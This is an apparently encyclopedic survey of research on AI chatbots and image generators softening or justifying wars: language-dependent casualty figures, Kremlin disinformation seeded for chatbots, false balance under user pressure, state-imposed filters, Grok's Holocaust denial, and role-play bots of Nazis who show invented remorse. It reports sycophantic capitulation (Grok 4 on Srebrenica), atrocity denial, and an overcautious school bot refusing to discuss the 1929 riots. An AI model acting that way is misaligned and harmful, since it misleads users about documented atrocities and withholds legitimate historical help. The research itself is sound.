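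The 1974 definition of aggression preserves the right of peoples under "colonial and racist regimes" to fight for independence and receive support, but leaves open whether that support may include another state's troops. Small operations, such as a single air strike on a militia across a border, are also uncertain cases because the Security Council may decide that they are not grave enough to count as aggression.

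The concept fits older wars badly. According to the ICRC, states regarded armed force as an acceptable way to settle disputes until the end of the First World War. A textbook can correctly say that a nineteenth-century conquest broke no international law of its day and still whitewash the conquest by leaving out the people the conquerors killed.

Whitewashing is hardest to judge in wars still being fought. Both sides usually claim self-defence, and although the ICRC points out that only one side can be legally justified in nearly all wars between states, it may take years to establish which. Early casualty figures are often wrong, and investigators may be unable to reach the site. Until they can, an honest account states who made each claim and what evidence supports it. Readers who want a firmer verdict may mistake this caution for whitewashing.

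## How language models come to soften or justify wars

A chatbot can whitewash a war without anyone intending it. Its training text in the user's language may be one-sided, or its web search may turn up a propaganda site. It may echo a user who has already taken a side, or treat a settled question as open because its developer trained it to be even-handed. The distortion can also be deliberate, as when a government or the model's owner builds a preferred version into the model, or a user asks for propaganda.

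These causes need different remedies. Blocking a propaganda site, for example, does nothing about slanted text the model has already learned from. Much of the research concerns Russia's war against Ukraine, so there is less evidence on how chatbots treat other wars.

### The same question in different languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in airstrikes. They randomly selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from a database of armed violence. Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. They used software to translate each question and ask it 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

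On average, the death tolls given in the answers were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). Some answers denied that the strike had happened or described a different event: 50 in Hebrew, 7 in Arabic, 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. A surprising number of the Turkish answers were about 13 Turks whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave, even though the question was about people killed by Turkey.

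When the researchers asked a more open question about what had happened in each strike, the Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

Steinert and Kazenwadel checked GPT-3.5's death tolls for the Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports from the following days and found them too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The model had probably confused small strikes with deadlier ones, or with running totals for a whole campaign. The lower Hebrew figures may therefore have been closer to the truth. The model's denials that a strike happened are better evidence of whitewashing than its lower death tolls in Hebrew and Turkish. These denials may reflect a lack of coverage in the attacker's press, since the researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one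 of the 50 Turkish strikes.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old. A small re-run on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

The nearest thing is a study of opinions rather than deaths. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten statements leaned towards Russia and ten towards Ukraine. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gives 67,200 ratings. The score for a language is

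balance = mean agreement with pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

on a scale from −100 to 100. The balance was negative in every language, so the models always leaned towards Ukraine, but by very different amounts. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, had the weakest lean, at −27.3.

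Chupilkin also matched languages to countries. Countries whose languages produced less pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People in those countries also tended to view Russia more favourably (r = 0.57).

A score nearer to zero, though, can mean either more agreement with Russia's case or weaker agreement with everything, as one might expect from a model that reads a language badly. Poor reading could explain the result in Sango, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since there is plenty of Russian text to learn from. Agreeing that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO is plainly whitewashing, but agreeing with the Russian side is not always so, because some of the statements are open to honest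 dispute, such as whether Western arms have prolonged the war.

The most likely cause is the models' training text, although Chupilkin did not trace any answer back to it. The paper cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further training on such material can shift a model's answers.

Some developers try to remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers excluded known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian web pages on subjects such as the war mostly repeat the state's view because the law suppresses other views, so the pages are a poor guide even to what Russians think. They believed they were the first to filter training text for state propaganda. But someone has to decide which topics and sites count as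 propaganda, and a crude filter would also discard Russian writing against the war.

The users a model was adapted for are a poor guide to how well it resists wartime disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open-weight models, built on the same base but further trained for different language communities, on ten wartime narratives. These included denial of the atrocities at Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users resisted it most. With only four models, this result may be due to chance, but a Ukrainian ministry choosing a chatbot would do well to test it in Russian.

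### What a chatbot finds when it searches

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and base their replies on the pages they find. A new site can therefore affect answers before any developer has trained a model on it.

*Stochastic lies*, an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), put 28 questions about Russian claims to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, four times each, in October 2023. Depending on the chatbot, between 27 and 44 percent of the answers differed at least partly from what three experts considered accurate. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre, but Bard treated a supposed Ukrainian genocide in Donbas as open to debate. Other departures were more forgivable. Estimates of Russian military deaths, for example, ranged from 34,000 to 300,000, but the experts could also give only a wide range.

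The same chatbot could, by chance, answer a question accurately once and inaccurately the next time. In the worst comparison, more than half of the answers changed when the questions were repeated.

Kremlin-run sites made up less than 1 percent of Perplexity's references, so the false claims mostly came from other sources. A chatbot may pick up a claim from a Reuters article that refutes it. Perplexity cited Wikipedia more than any other source, in about 13 percent of references. This is also a weakness, because DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have steadily cited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites.

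The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. Few people read them. DW reported that some of the network's sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT gets more than 14.4 million visits. Analysts suspect that the articles are meant to influence chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers.

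*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues (2025), disputes both the figure and the explanation. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported disinformation and 34 (8 percent) cited Pravda sites. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim.

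Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about topics that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics with so little good information that a search returns whatever exists. They think the solution is more good journalism on neglected topics, and they warn that exaggerating Russia's influence over AI helps the Kremlin.

The two explanations can both be true, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. The study is also a better test of searching than of training, because a citation shows which page the chatbot found, but a model trained on millions of Pravda articles could repeat their claims without citing anything. The study does establish that an ordinary question about the war was unlikely to bring up the network in April 2025.

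*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a later investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The institute tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics in five European languages. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited sources attributable to the Russian state, but the whole set contained only two links to the Pravda network. The language of the question made little difference, unlike in the studies of training.

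A domain blocklist would catch many of these sources but not all. ChatGPT cited an RT article on alleged Ukrainian war crimes in its Spanish, Italian and German answers, but the link led to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. Citing a source is also weaker evidence of softening or justifying a war than endorsing it. A reply about Moscow's position may reasonably link to the Russian foreign ministry if it identifies the source.

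Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes a harder test by the British think tank Demos. Its researchers tested chatbots on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The claims included one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. The chatbots rejected or debunked the claim in question in some way in 52 percent of answers, and treated it as legitimate or endorsed it in 16.6 percent. Most of the other answers discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source.

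OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers. Mistral said the test used a bare model rather than its finished product. These are fair reasons not to apply the figures to ordinary users, but other companies can build products on bare models.

The highest figures, from October 2026, are in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its 128 answers on contested matters, and Mistral did so in 71 percent of its 128. A contested claim may turn out to be true, so these percentages don't measure false claims alone.

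| Test | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | Five common topics, some with a slanted question | Cited a Russian state source | 18% |
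| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Treated the claim as legitimate or endorsed it | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated a contested or false claim | 70–71% |

The tests asked different things and counted different outcomes, so these figures can't be read as a trend. The rate depends mostly on how obscure the question is. That is reassuring about Bucha, which thousands of journalists have covered, but much less so about a killing in a village that no reporter has reached.

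The problem has persisted as models have improved. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had again found chatbots using these outlets. Other states also publish for foreign readers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that a model's answers differed more between languages when it could search them, especially those aimed at foreigners.

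### Agreeing with the user

The phrasing of a question can bias a chatbot towards one side. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, chatbots cited Russian state sources 11 percent of the time for neutral questions, 18 percent for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view (such as why NATO had started the war), and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for such a view.

Part of this increase is unavoidable, because someone who asks for examples of an allegation will find them on the sites that make that allegation. The investigators also classed a journalist's request for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians as malicious, though a real journalist could ask the same thing in good faith. The better test is whether the chatbot abandons an established fact because the user wants it to.

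Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A model wrote 15 scenarios based on real conflicts, and a peacebuilding practitioner reviewed them. Each scenario had a basic version and five variations, for 90 conversations per configuration. In one variation, the user pressed for "balance" or said the request was purely academic. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a failure, such as a reply that presented genocide denial as a valid position.

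Overall failure rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for Grok 4. Most models failed much more often under pressure for balance. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 13 percent on the basic scenarios to 100 percent, and the rates for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both rose from 20 to 87 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking stayed at 7 percent.

In one conversation, the user said that Serbian partners wanted a summary about Srebrenica to leave the word "genocide" out of its opening and treat the matter as an open question. Grok 4 complied, changing the title to refer to "events" and presenting the legal classification later as one perspective among others. Presenting the rulings of two international courts this way misleads readers, even if the summary still identifies the killers and the victims.

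Users can also introduce a government's framing with a single word. In another conversation, an aid worker used a slur for the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar, and complained that they were demanding special treatment. Grok 4 did not object to the slur, and said that the name "Rohingya" is disputed and that Myanmar's government does not recognise it.

These failure rates are rough estimates. Each configuration had only 15 conversations under pressure, one per scenario, so 87 percent means 13 failures. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested, and all the conversations were in English. Still, the gap between one failure and 13 or 15 is too large to explain by chance. The problem is also avoidable, since GPT-5.4-mini failed far less often overall than the older GPT-4o-mini.

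### Balance on questions that are settled

Developers train models to avoid taking sides in politics, which is sensible for policy disputes such as those over tax rates. Kryshtal argues that the same neutrality does harm when a court has already established who committed an atrocity, because a model that has learned to present both sides of every argument will also do so for a massacre.

This explanation is plausible, but Kryshtal's experiment can't distinguish it from two others. The models' training data may have included too little about why balance can mislead after an atrocity, or the models may tend to give answers that please the user. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would be trained to be even-handed, and then ask both about Srebrenica. No published study seems to have done this.

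False balance can occur without any pressure from the user. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that the research project Policy Genome tested six chatbots by asking who had "provoked" the conflict in Ukraine. Grok answered that the question was "highly contentious and depends on one's perspective". The project's founder criticised other Western chatbots for similar answers, although none of them endorsed Russian propaganda.

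The question's wording is a problem because "provoked" conflates what led to the invasion with who was to blame for it. Claude separated the two in a later comparison, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). Its answer included the argument that NATO had provoked Russia, but presented it as a minority view that did not provide a legal justification.

In the comparison, five chatbots from five countries answered the same nine questions on 21 July 2026. When asked who was responsible for the war continuing, France's Mistral named Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting", and the Western countries that sent military aid. This is a clear case of false balance, because it assigns part of the blame to self-defence. However, it was a single answer from a free account, and Mistral had just put the primary responsibility for starting the war on Russia and its president.

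*America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) is an opinion essay written in early March, during the American campaign against Iran. Salvaggio argues more broadly that chatbots can make violence "feel reasonable" without stating anything false. In Salvaggio's view, chatbots describe violence in the kind of abstract language that Orwell criticized politicians for using, and readers feel they have responded to a war when they have only been informed about it.

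The evidence that language models soften war is slight. Salvaggio asked a chatbot to describe, without euphemism, what happens when bombs hit children at school, and the reply disappeared immediately for breaking the usage policy. Other models gave graphic descriptions, which suggests that abstraction is a choice by some developers rather than built into the technology. Salvaggio's essay also doesn't compare chatbots with newspapers or encyclopedias, which can be just as detached. But the deleted reply is a useful example of how a safeguard against graphic violence can sanitise a war.

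### Official versions built into a model

For a study published in January 2026, Policy Genome asked each chatbot seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One of the chatbots was Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex. In the opinion article *I tested Russia's AI*, the project's founder, Samokhodskyi, reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86 percent) and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English.

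Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's screen while asking in English whether the Bucha massacre had been staged. Alice began by correctly holding Russian forces responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the answer. This suggests that the underlying model had learned the facts and a separate filter removed its answer. Slanted training text would not easily explain the switch.

DeepSeek is a less clear case. Its English and Ukrainian answers correctly identified Russia as the aggressor, but two of its seven Russian answers adopted the Kremlin's terms, including "special military operation". Russian text in its training data could explain this without any decision in Beijing. StopFake, a site that tracks Russian disinformation, describes an Estonian report with better evidence of an official line. When asked about Bucha, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted,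 that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue".

Alice answered English questions more openly by July 2026, when Russia Matters ran its comparison. It declined to say who was responsible for starting the war, replying in Russian that it was best to remain silent on some topics. But when asked whether the conflict was a war or a special military operation, it called it a war and added that international law had characterised it as an act of aggression. Asking only the second question would have made Alice seem much more candid than it was. The comparison did not repeat the questions in Russian, the language in which Alice had done worst.

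### Pictures with nobody in them

Image generators can beautify a war visually. *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) compared Midjourney, an American generator, with Kandinsky, developed by a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. In March 2024 the researchers asked both for "a professional photo" of 41 Ukrainian towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. NATO had done none of these things, but the researchers included it to see whether the generators would illustrate a fiction from Russian propaganda.

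Midjourney produced a picture for every request, including those for imaginary attacks by NATO. Kandinsky blocked 49 percent of the requests. It blocked every request for a Russian attack and any prompt containing the word "Ukraine", but it depicted some attacks by NATO. It also blocked some requests for towns "liberated" by Russia, the Kremlin's own term, so a simple pro-Kremlin rule doesn't explain all of these results.

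When asked for pictures of Mariupol or Popasna under Russian occupation, the American generator Midjourney mostly showed intact towns with Orthodox churches, often in sunshine, although Russian forces had destroyed large parts of both places. Kandinsky's pictures were greyer and contained more ruins. Both generators rarely showed people and almost never showed anyone dead or wounded, so victims and perpetrators were largely missing.

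Asking for a professional photo probably encouraged attractive images, and the study did not compare the results with requests for the same towns in peacetime. Both generators have also changed since March 2024. A picture of an unharmed Mariupol is more misleading than a vague sentence about the city, because viewers may take the picture for a photograph.

### Grok and the Holocaust

A chatbot's owner can affect what it says about an atrocity without government involvement. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on Elon Musk's social network X. In May 2025 it cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. A later reply from Grok attributed this to an unauthorised change to its instructions. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, though xAI had admitted such a change after Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated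 conversations. That July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update that had made it copy extremist views from users' posts.

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfecting against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. After protests, including from the Auschwitz museum, Grok posted that its earlier reply was wrong and that the Nazis had used the chambers for mass murder. Grok had been answering a post by a French Holocaust denier, and the reply more likely came from agreeing with the surrounding conversation than from a lack of reliable sources, since the Holocaust is among the best documented crimes in history. Nobody outside xAI can confirm the cause.

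Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. The Paris prosecutor's office added Grok's remarks to an investigation of X that it had opened earlier in 2025 over the network's algorithms. In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for voluntary interviews in April. The case raises the question of who committed the offence when no person wrote the statement, which older laws on denial did not have to address.

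### Propaganda on request

Sometimes a model softens or justifies a war simply because a user asks it for propaganda. AIR-Bench 2024 found that models seldom refused requests to whitewash war, and Midjourney illustrated Russian "liberation" as readily as Russian occupation. A model that complies saves a propagandist time, but that matters only if its output persuades people or lets a campaign grow.

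The best-known test of persuasion, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns, including one claiming that the United States had fabricated reports of chemical attacks by the Syrian government. They had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among respondents who had not read an article, 24.4 percent agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

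Even an old model came close to matching professional propagandists. But the participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, and nobody presented the opposing view. Outside an experiment, people forget what they read, and many never see the article. A chatbot may be more persuasive than an article because it can answer objections. Chupilkin cites experiments in which GPT-4 persuaded people in online debates, and others in which biased AI systems made people's judgements more biased.

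Unlike propaganda, which openly argues for something, most of the answers described above soften a war by omission or misplaced balance. Chupilkin says that nobody yet knows whether such answers change what users believe about the war in Ukraine. The audience is large enough for the question to matter. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 10 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. Some of the harm, such as the insult to survivors, doesn't depend on persuasion.

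Influence campaigns already use these tools. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, it published more than twice as many, and readers found them about as persuasive as before. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that OpenAI has banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network that used ChatGPT to produce material for influence campaigns.

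Other operations try to influence chatbots rather than use them. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe "Project 2026", a plan to supply search engines and chatbots with false information through reference sites that resemble Wikipedia, along with fake news outlets and think tanks. The plan for Germany alone involved about 200,000 web pages.

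Plans like these are poor evidence of results, because contractors have an incentive to impress the officials who pay them. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the company created thousands of fake sites. Bloomberg, as relayed by InternetUA, made a smaller claim about the Wikipedia imitations, reporting that at least three existed and that their hosting provider later blocked them.

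## Chatbots that play people from history

In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tested a chatbot that spoke as Anne Frank, the Jewish girl who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis and died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp at 15. SchoolAI, a Utah company, had made it for classroom use. The bot presented a persona of a minor and also whitewashed an atrocity, because it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. "Instead of focusing on blame," it told Schönemann, "let's remember the importance of learning from the past." It then asked him how understanding history could make the world more tolerant.

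In *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, Wilkins reports that Schönemann called the Anne Frank chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said it "violates every premise of Holocaust-education". Better answers could address the second objection, but the first applies to any chatbot that speaks as Anne Frank.

According to SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), the Anne Frank bot gave incomplete answers to questions such as "Who killed you?" because the company had told the model to keep its answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of a lesson. In the company's example, the bot said, "I died of illness in a concentration camp", and changed the subject to building a better future. She probably did die of typhus, but the answer leaves out who had imprisoned her.

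SchoolAI then instructed its historical characters to answer hard questions directly and add out-of-character notes. In its example of a new reply, the bot gives the place and date of Anne Frank's death, and a note in brackets names the Nazi regime. Back in character, the bot adds, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." Anne Frank wrote something like this in hiding, a few weeks before her arrest, but nobody knows whether she still believed it in Bergen-Belsen.

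The instruction to stay in character can't fully explain the bot's mildness, because the real Anne Frank was blunter. In October 1942 she wrote in her diary that the Germans were probably murdering the Jews they deported, and that British radio had reported the use of gas. The lesson's theme, the underlying model's training, or both may have pushed the bot towards an uplifting message.

### Nazis who apologise

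An earlier app had the same problem with perpetrators. In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer in San Jose, launched Historical Figures, which used GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. Its chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, the SS leader who directed the Holocaust, said his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them, according to The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*. The real Himmler told SS officers in October 1943 that exterminating the Jews was a glorious page in their history.

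The app's version of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed that he had not been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews, according to *AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress (Makhortykh, 2024). In other conversations, which The Daily Wire relayed from NBC News, the same character repented and called antisemitism wrong, while the app's Himmler denied any responsibility.

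A pupil who talks to the remorseful Himmler at least learns that the Holocaust happened and was wrong, but is also told that its organiser lost control of events and was sorry afterwards. This account hides the important fact that many of the people who carried out the Holocaust thought they were right.

Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. The bot said that his reputation rested on "a few isolated incidents", although Ford's newspaper had published antisemitic articles for years. It also said that he deeply regretted the articles. Cooper said it was as if all the app's historical figures had hired "the same PR consultants". The claim about Ford's regret is harder to judge than the one about Himmler's, because Ford signed a public apology in 1927 but accepted a medal from Nazi Germany in 1938. A good answer would mention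 both the apology and the medal.

Mezha reported that the app's store page rated it suitable for children aged nine and over, and that each chat opened with a warning that the character might not be historically accurate. Few nine-year-olds could act on that warning. The app was free, but users had to pay to chat with the Hitler character.

### Why perpetrators repent and victims forgive

Developers train models not to produce hateful speech. If a pupil asks a simulated Goebbels what he thinks of Jews, an accurate answer would be hateful. The model could refuse, but its instructions tell it to stay in character. It can satisfy both the training and the instructions by playing a Goebbels who has changed his mind, which misrepresents history. Safeguards are less likely to block an angry victim, but developers also train chatbots to be courteous and positive, which could explain why the simulated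 Anne Frank avoids blaming anyone.

According to The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, the app's developer acknowledged on Reddit that GPT-3's flagging of controversial content was a limitation.

There is broader evidence from fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model looked for words, thoughts and actions that didn't fit the character and graded each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

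S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·Dₘ + 0.15·T,

where D is the sum of the grades, Dₘ is the worst single grade and T is the number of times the character speaks. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had most trouble with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and those with the strictest safety training did particularly badly as villains.

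The gap between paragons and villains is modest, about one extra minor lapse per character. The study also didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so part of the gap may have another cause, such as the scarcity of villains in the stories models learn from. The models often failed by making a subtle villain crudely aggressive rather than remorseful.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gives a stronger counterexample. When the researchers told ChatGPT to speak as Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader during the wars of the 1990s, it called a man named Bjorn "a cowardly weasel". A persona can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as trigger it. Neither result is good history, because a ranting Milošević and a repentant one would both teach a class little about how he gained power.

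Portraying a victim as forgiving can be accurate. Eva Kor, on whom Nazi doctors experimented at Auschwitz when she was a child, returned there in 1995 and read out a statement forgiving all Nazis in her own name. Other survivors objected. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, point out that a chatbot could misrepresent Kor either by stressing her anger or by reducing her to her forgiveness. A model that makes every victim forgiving would be roughly right about Kor, but only because she happened to forgive.

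### A school chatbot that refused to discuss 1929

Caution can also stop a chatbot from discussing an atrocity at all. Israel's Education Ministry introduced Q, an AI assistant for schools, in a programme that starts in the fourth grade. A teacher asked it for a text with three historical examples of Arabs abusing Jews. Q objected to the wording and offered to discuss a specific event. The teacher suggested the riots of 1929 in British-ruled Palestine, in which Arab rioters murdered more than 130 Jews, many of them in Hebron. Q declined because the question might hurt people. When the teacher asked only for the historical context of the riots, Q said it would not continue until the teacher had sought "mental health help" and listed helplines.

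This account comes from All Israel News' *‘Progressive indoctrination’ via AI?*, which relays a report in the newspaper Israel Hayom. The report covers a complaint by a group of campaigning organisations. The group accused Q of a progressive political agenda, so it had a reason to choose the worst example it could find. All Israel News describes the case as a refusal to discuss the Hebron massacre, but the questions it quotes mention only the 1929 riots. The ministry denied any bias and blamed early "glitches". It also said that the messages no longer appeared, which nearly confirms that they once did.

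A second outlet, Ynetnews, supports only part of the story. Its article *Education ministry AI system criticized over controversial responses* reports a similar refusal by a separate system that the ministry had built for state-religious schools, but does not mention 1929. That system called the actions of Baruch Goldstein, an Israeli settler who shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron in 1994, terrorism. When asked the same about Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the attack of 7 October 2023, it declined to answer on the grounds that the question was political. The education minister suspended the system after teachers and parents complained.

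Neither case proves a political agenda. Q may have offered helplines because it misclassified a question about violence as a sign of distress, and a filter could easily treat two names differently by accident. But a teacher who gets a refusal can at least see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere, whereas pupils who hear a Himmler chatbot apologise get no sign that they need to.

### Documents, narrators and bans

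A developer can require a character to answer from documents. *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers*, Humy.ai's home page, advertises more than 1,200 historical figures and says that each quotation links to the page it came from. Such links would catch simple errors, such as the claim by an AI-generated Anne Frank on TikTok that the Nazis had murdered her in Auschwitz, which Berendsen criticises in *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust*. They would also make invented remorse easier to detect, since a pupil could look for the source and find none. However, the model would still write the sentences between the quotations.

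Limiting a chatbot to a person's own writings helps less with the hardest questions. Anne Frank's diary ends three days before her arrest, so a bot limited to it could not say how she died. A Goebbels bot limited to his writings would portray him accurately, but it would also repeat speeches he wrote to make people hate Jews.

A chatbot that narrates instead of playing Himmler can report that he praised the killings to his officers in 1943 without performing the speech or inventing remorse for him. For chatbots that represent survivors, Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest using the third person ("Eva mentioned"), or saying "I" only when quoting testimony and adding a disclaimer to everything else. This makes the conversation less immersive, as they acknowledge, but that is a minor drawback in a lesson on genocide.

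Some classroom bots already step out of role when a pupil strays from the subject. *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?* (Klein, 2025) describes a teacher asking a simulated Agatha Christie for her favourite Marvel film. The bot "broke character" and explained that the films came after her time. In 2023, the Historical Figures version of Fred Trump, Donald Trump's father, stayed in role and recounted a game of beer pong with Senator Joseph McCarthy. But spotting an anachronism is easier than recognising that a sentence about forgiveness has no basis in the sources.

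Another option is to exclude certain historical figures. Teachers who use the tool that Klein describes can limit pupils to an approved list, and a class loses very little if Hitler is left off. A list works less well for people whose crimes or prejudices are only part of their story. Many teachers would include Henry Ford for the assembly line and Anne Frank because she was a victim.

The strictest remedy is to rule out first-person role-play of both victims and perpetrators. Guidance from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, which Makhortykh quotes in the UNESCO report, warns teachers about exercises that ask pupils to imagine taking part in the Holocaust. Some pupils may be attracted by the "glamour" of the Nazis, while others may relive their own traumas. The guidance concerns role-play by pupils, but questioning a lifelike Himmler chatbot carries some of the same risks.

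People could still hear from survivors under such a ban. In Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project, survivors recorded video answers to many questions, and software plays the clip that best fits what a visitor asks. Eva Kor recorded hers in 2016, three years before she died. If no answer fits, the software plays a clip in which she asks the visitor to rephrase the question or says that she has no comment. It may choose the wrong clip, but it can't make her say anything new. Kor also speaks as an adult remembering her childhood, so pupils can learn what a child went through without using a chatbot that plays a child.

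For victims and perpetrators of atrocities, recorded testimony or a third-person narrator is better than generated first-person speech. The case for banning such speech is much weaker for someone like Agatha Christie, because an invented remark does little harm.

### What teachers say and what nobody has measured

Teachers who like these chatbots mostly say the bots hold pupils' attention. Heather Brown, the Illinois teacher in Klein's article, hated memorising dates at school and uses the bots to help pupils prepare for a pretend wax museum, where they dress up as people they have studied. She says pupils still have to do the research. Teachers told SchoolAI that its characters were "mostly accurate", but the teachers wanted more detail and direct citations. SchoolAI asked teachers who already used the product, so it was unlikely to hear from those who had rejected it.

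In a 2023 Education Week article, the English teacher Pam Amendola said she had no confidence that the bots would give students factual information. The same article compared the bots with actors at historical museums. If a visitor asked about aliens landing in Colonial Williamsburg, an actor would deflect the question in character, while a bot would probably agree that the landing had been scary.

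UNESCO's report takes a mixed view of the technology. Makhortykh thinks conversations with recorded survivors may encourage empathy and let pupils ask about what interests them. But the report advises teachers to explain the history and the technology first, and to avoid virtual-reality simulations of concentration camps altogether. It also notes that there is little evidence that virtual or augmented reality improves learning.

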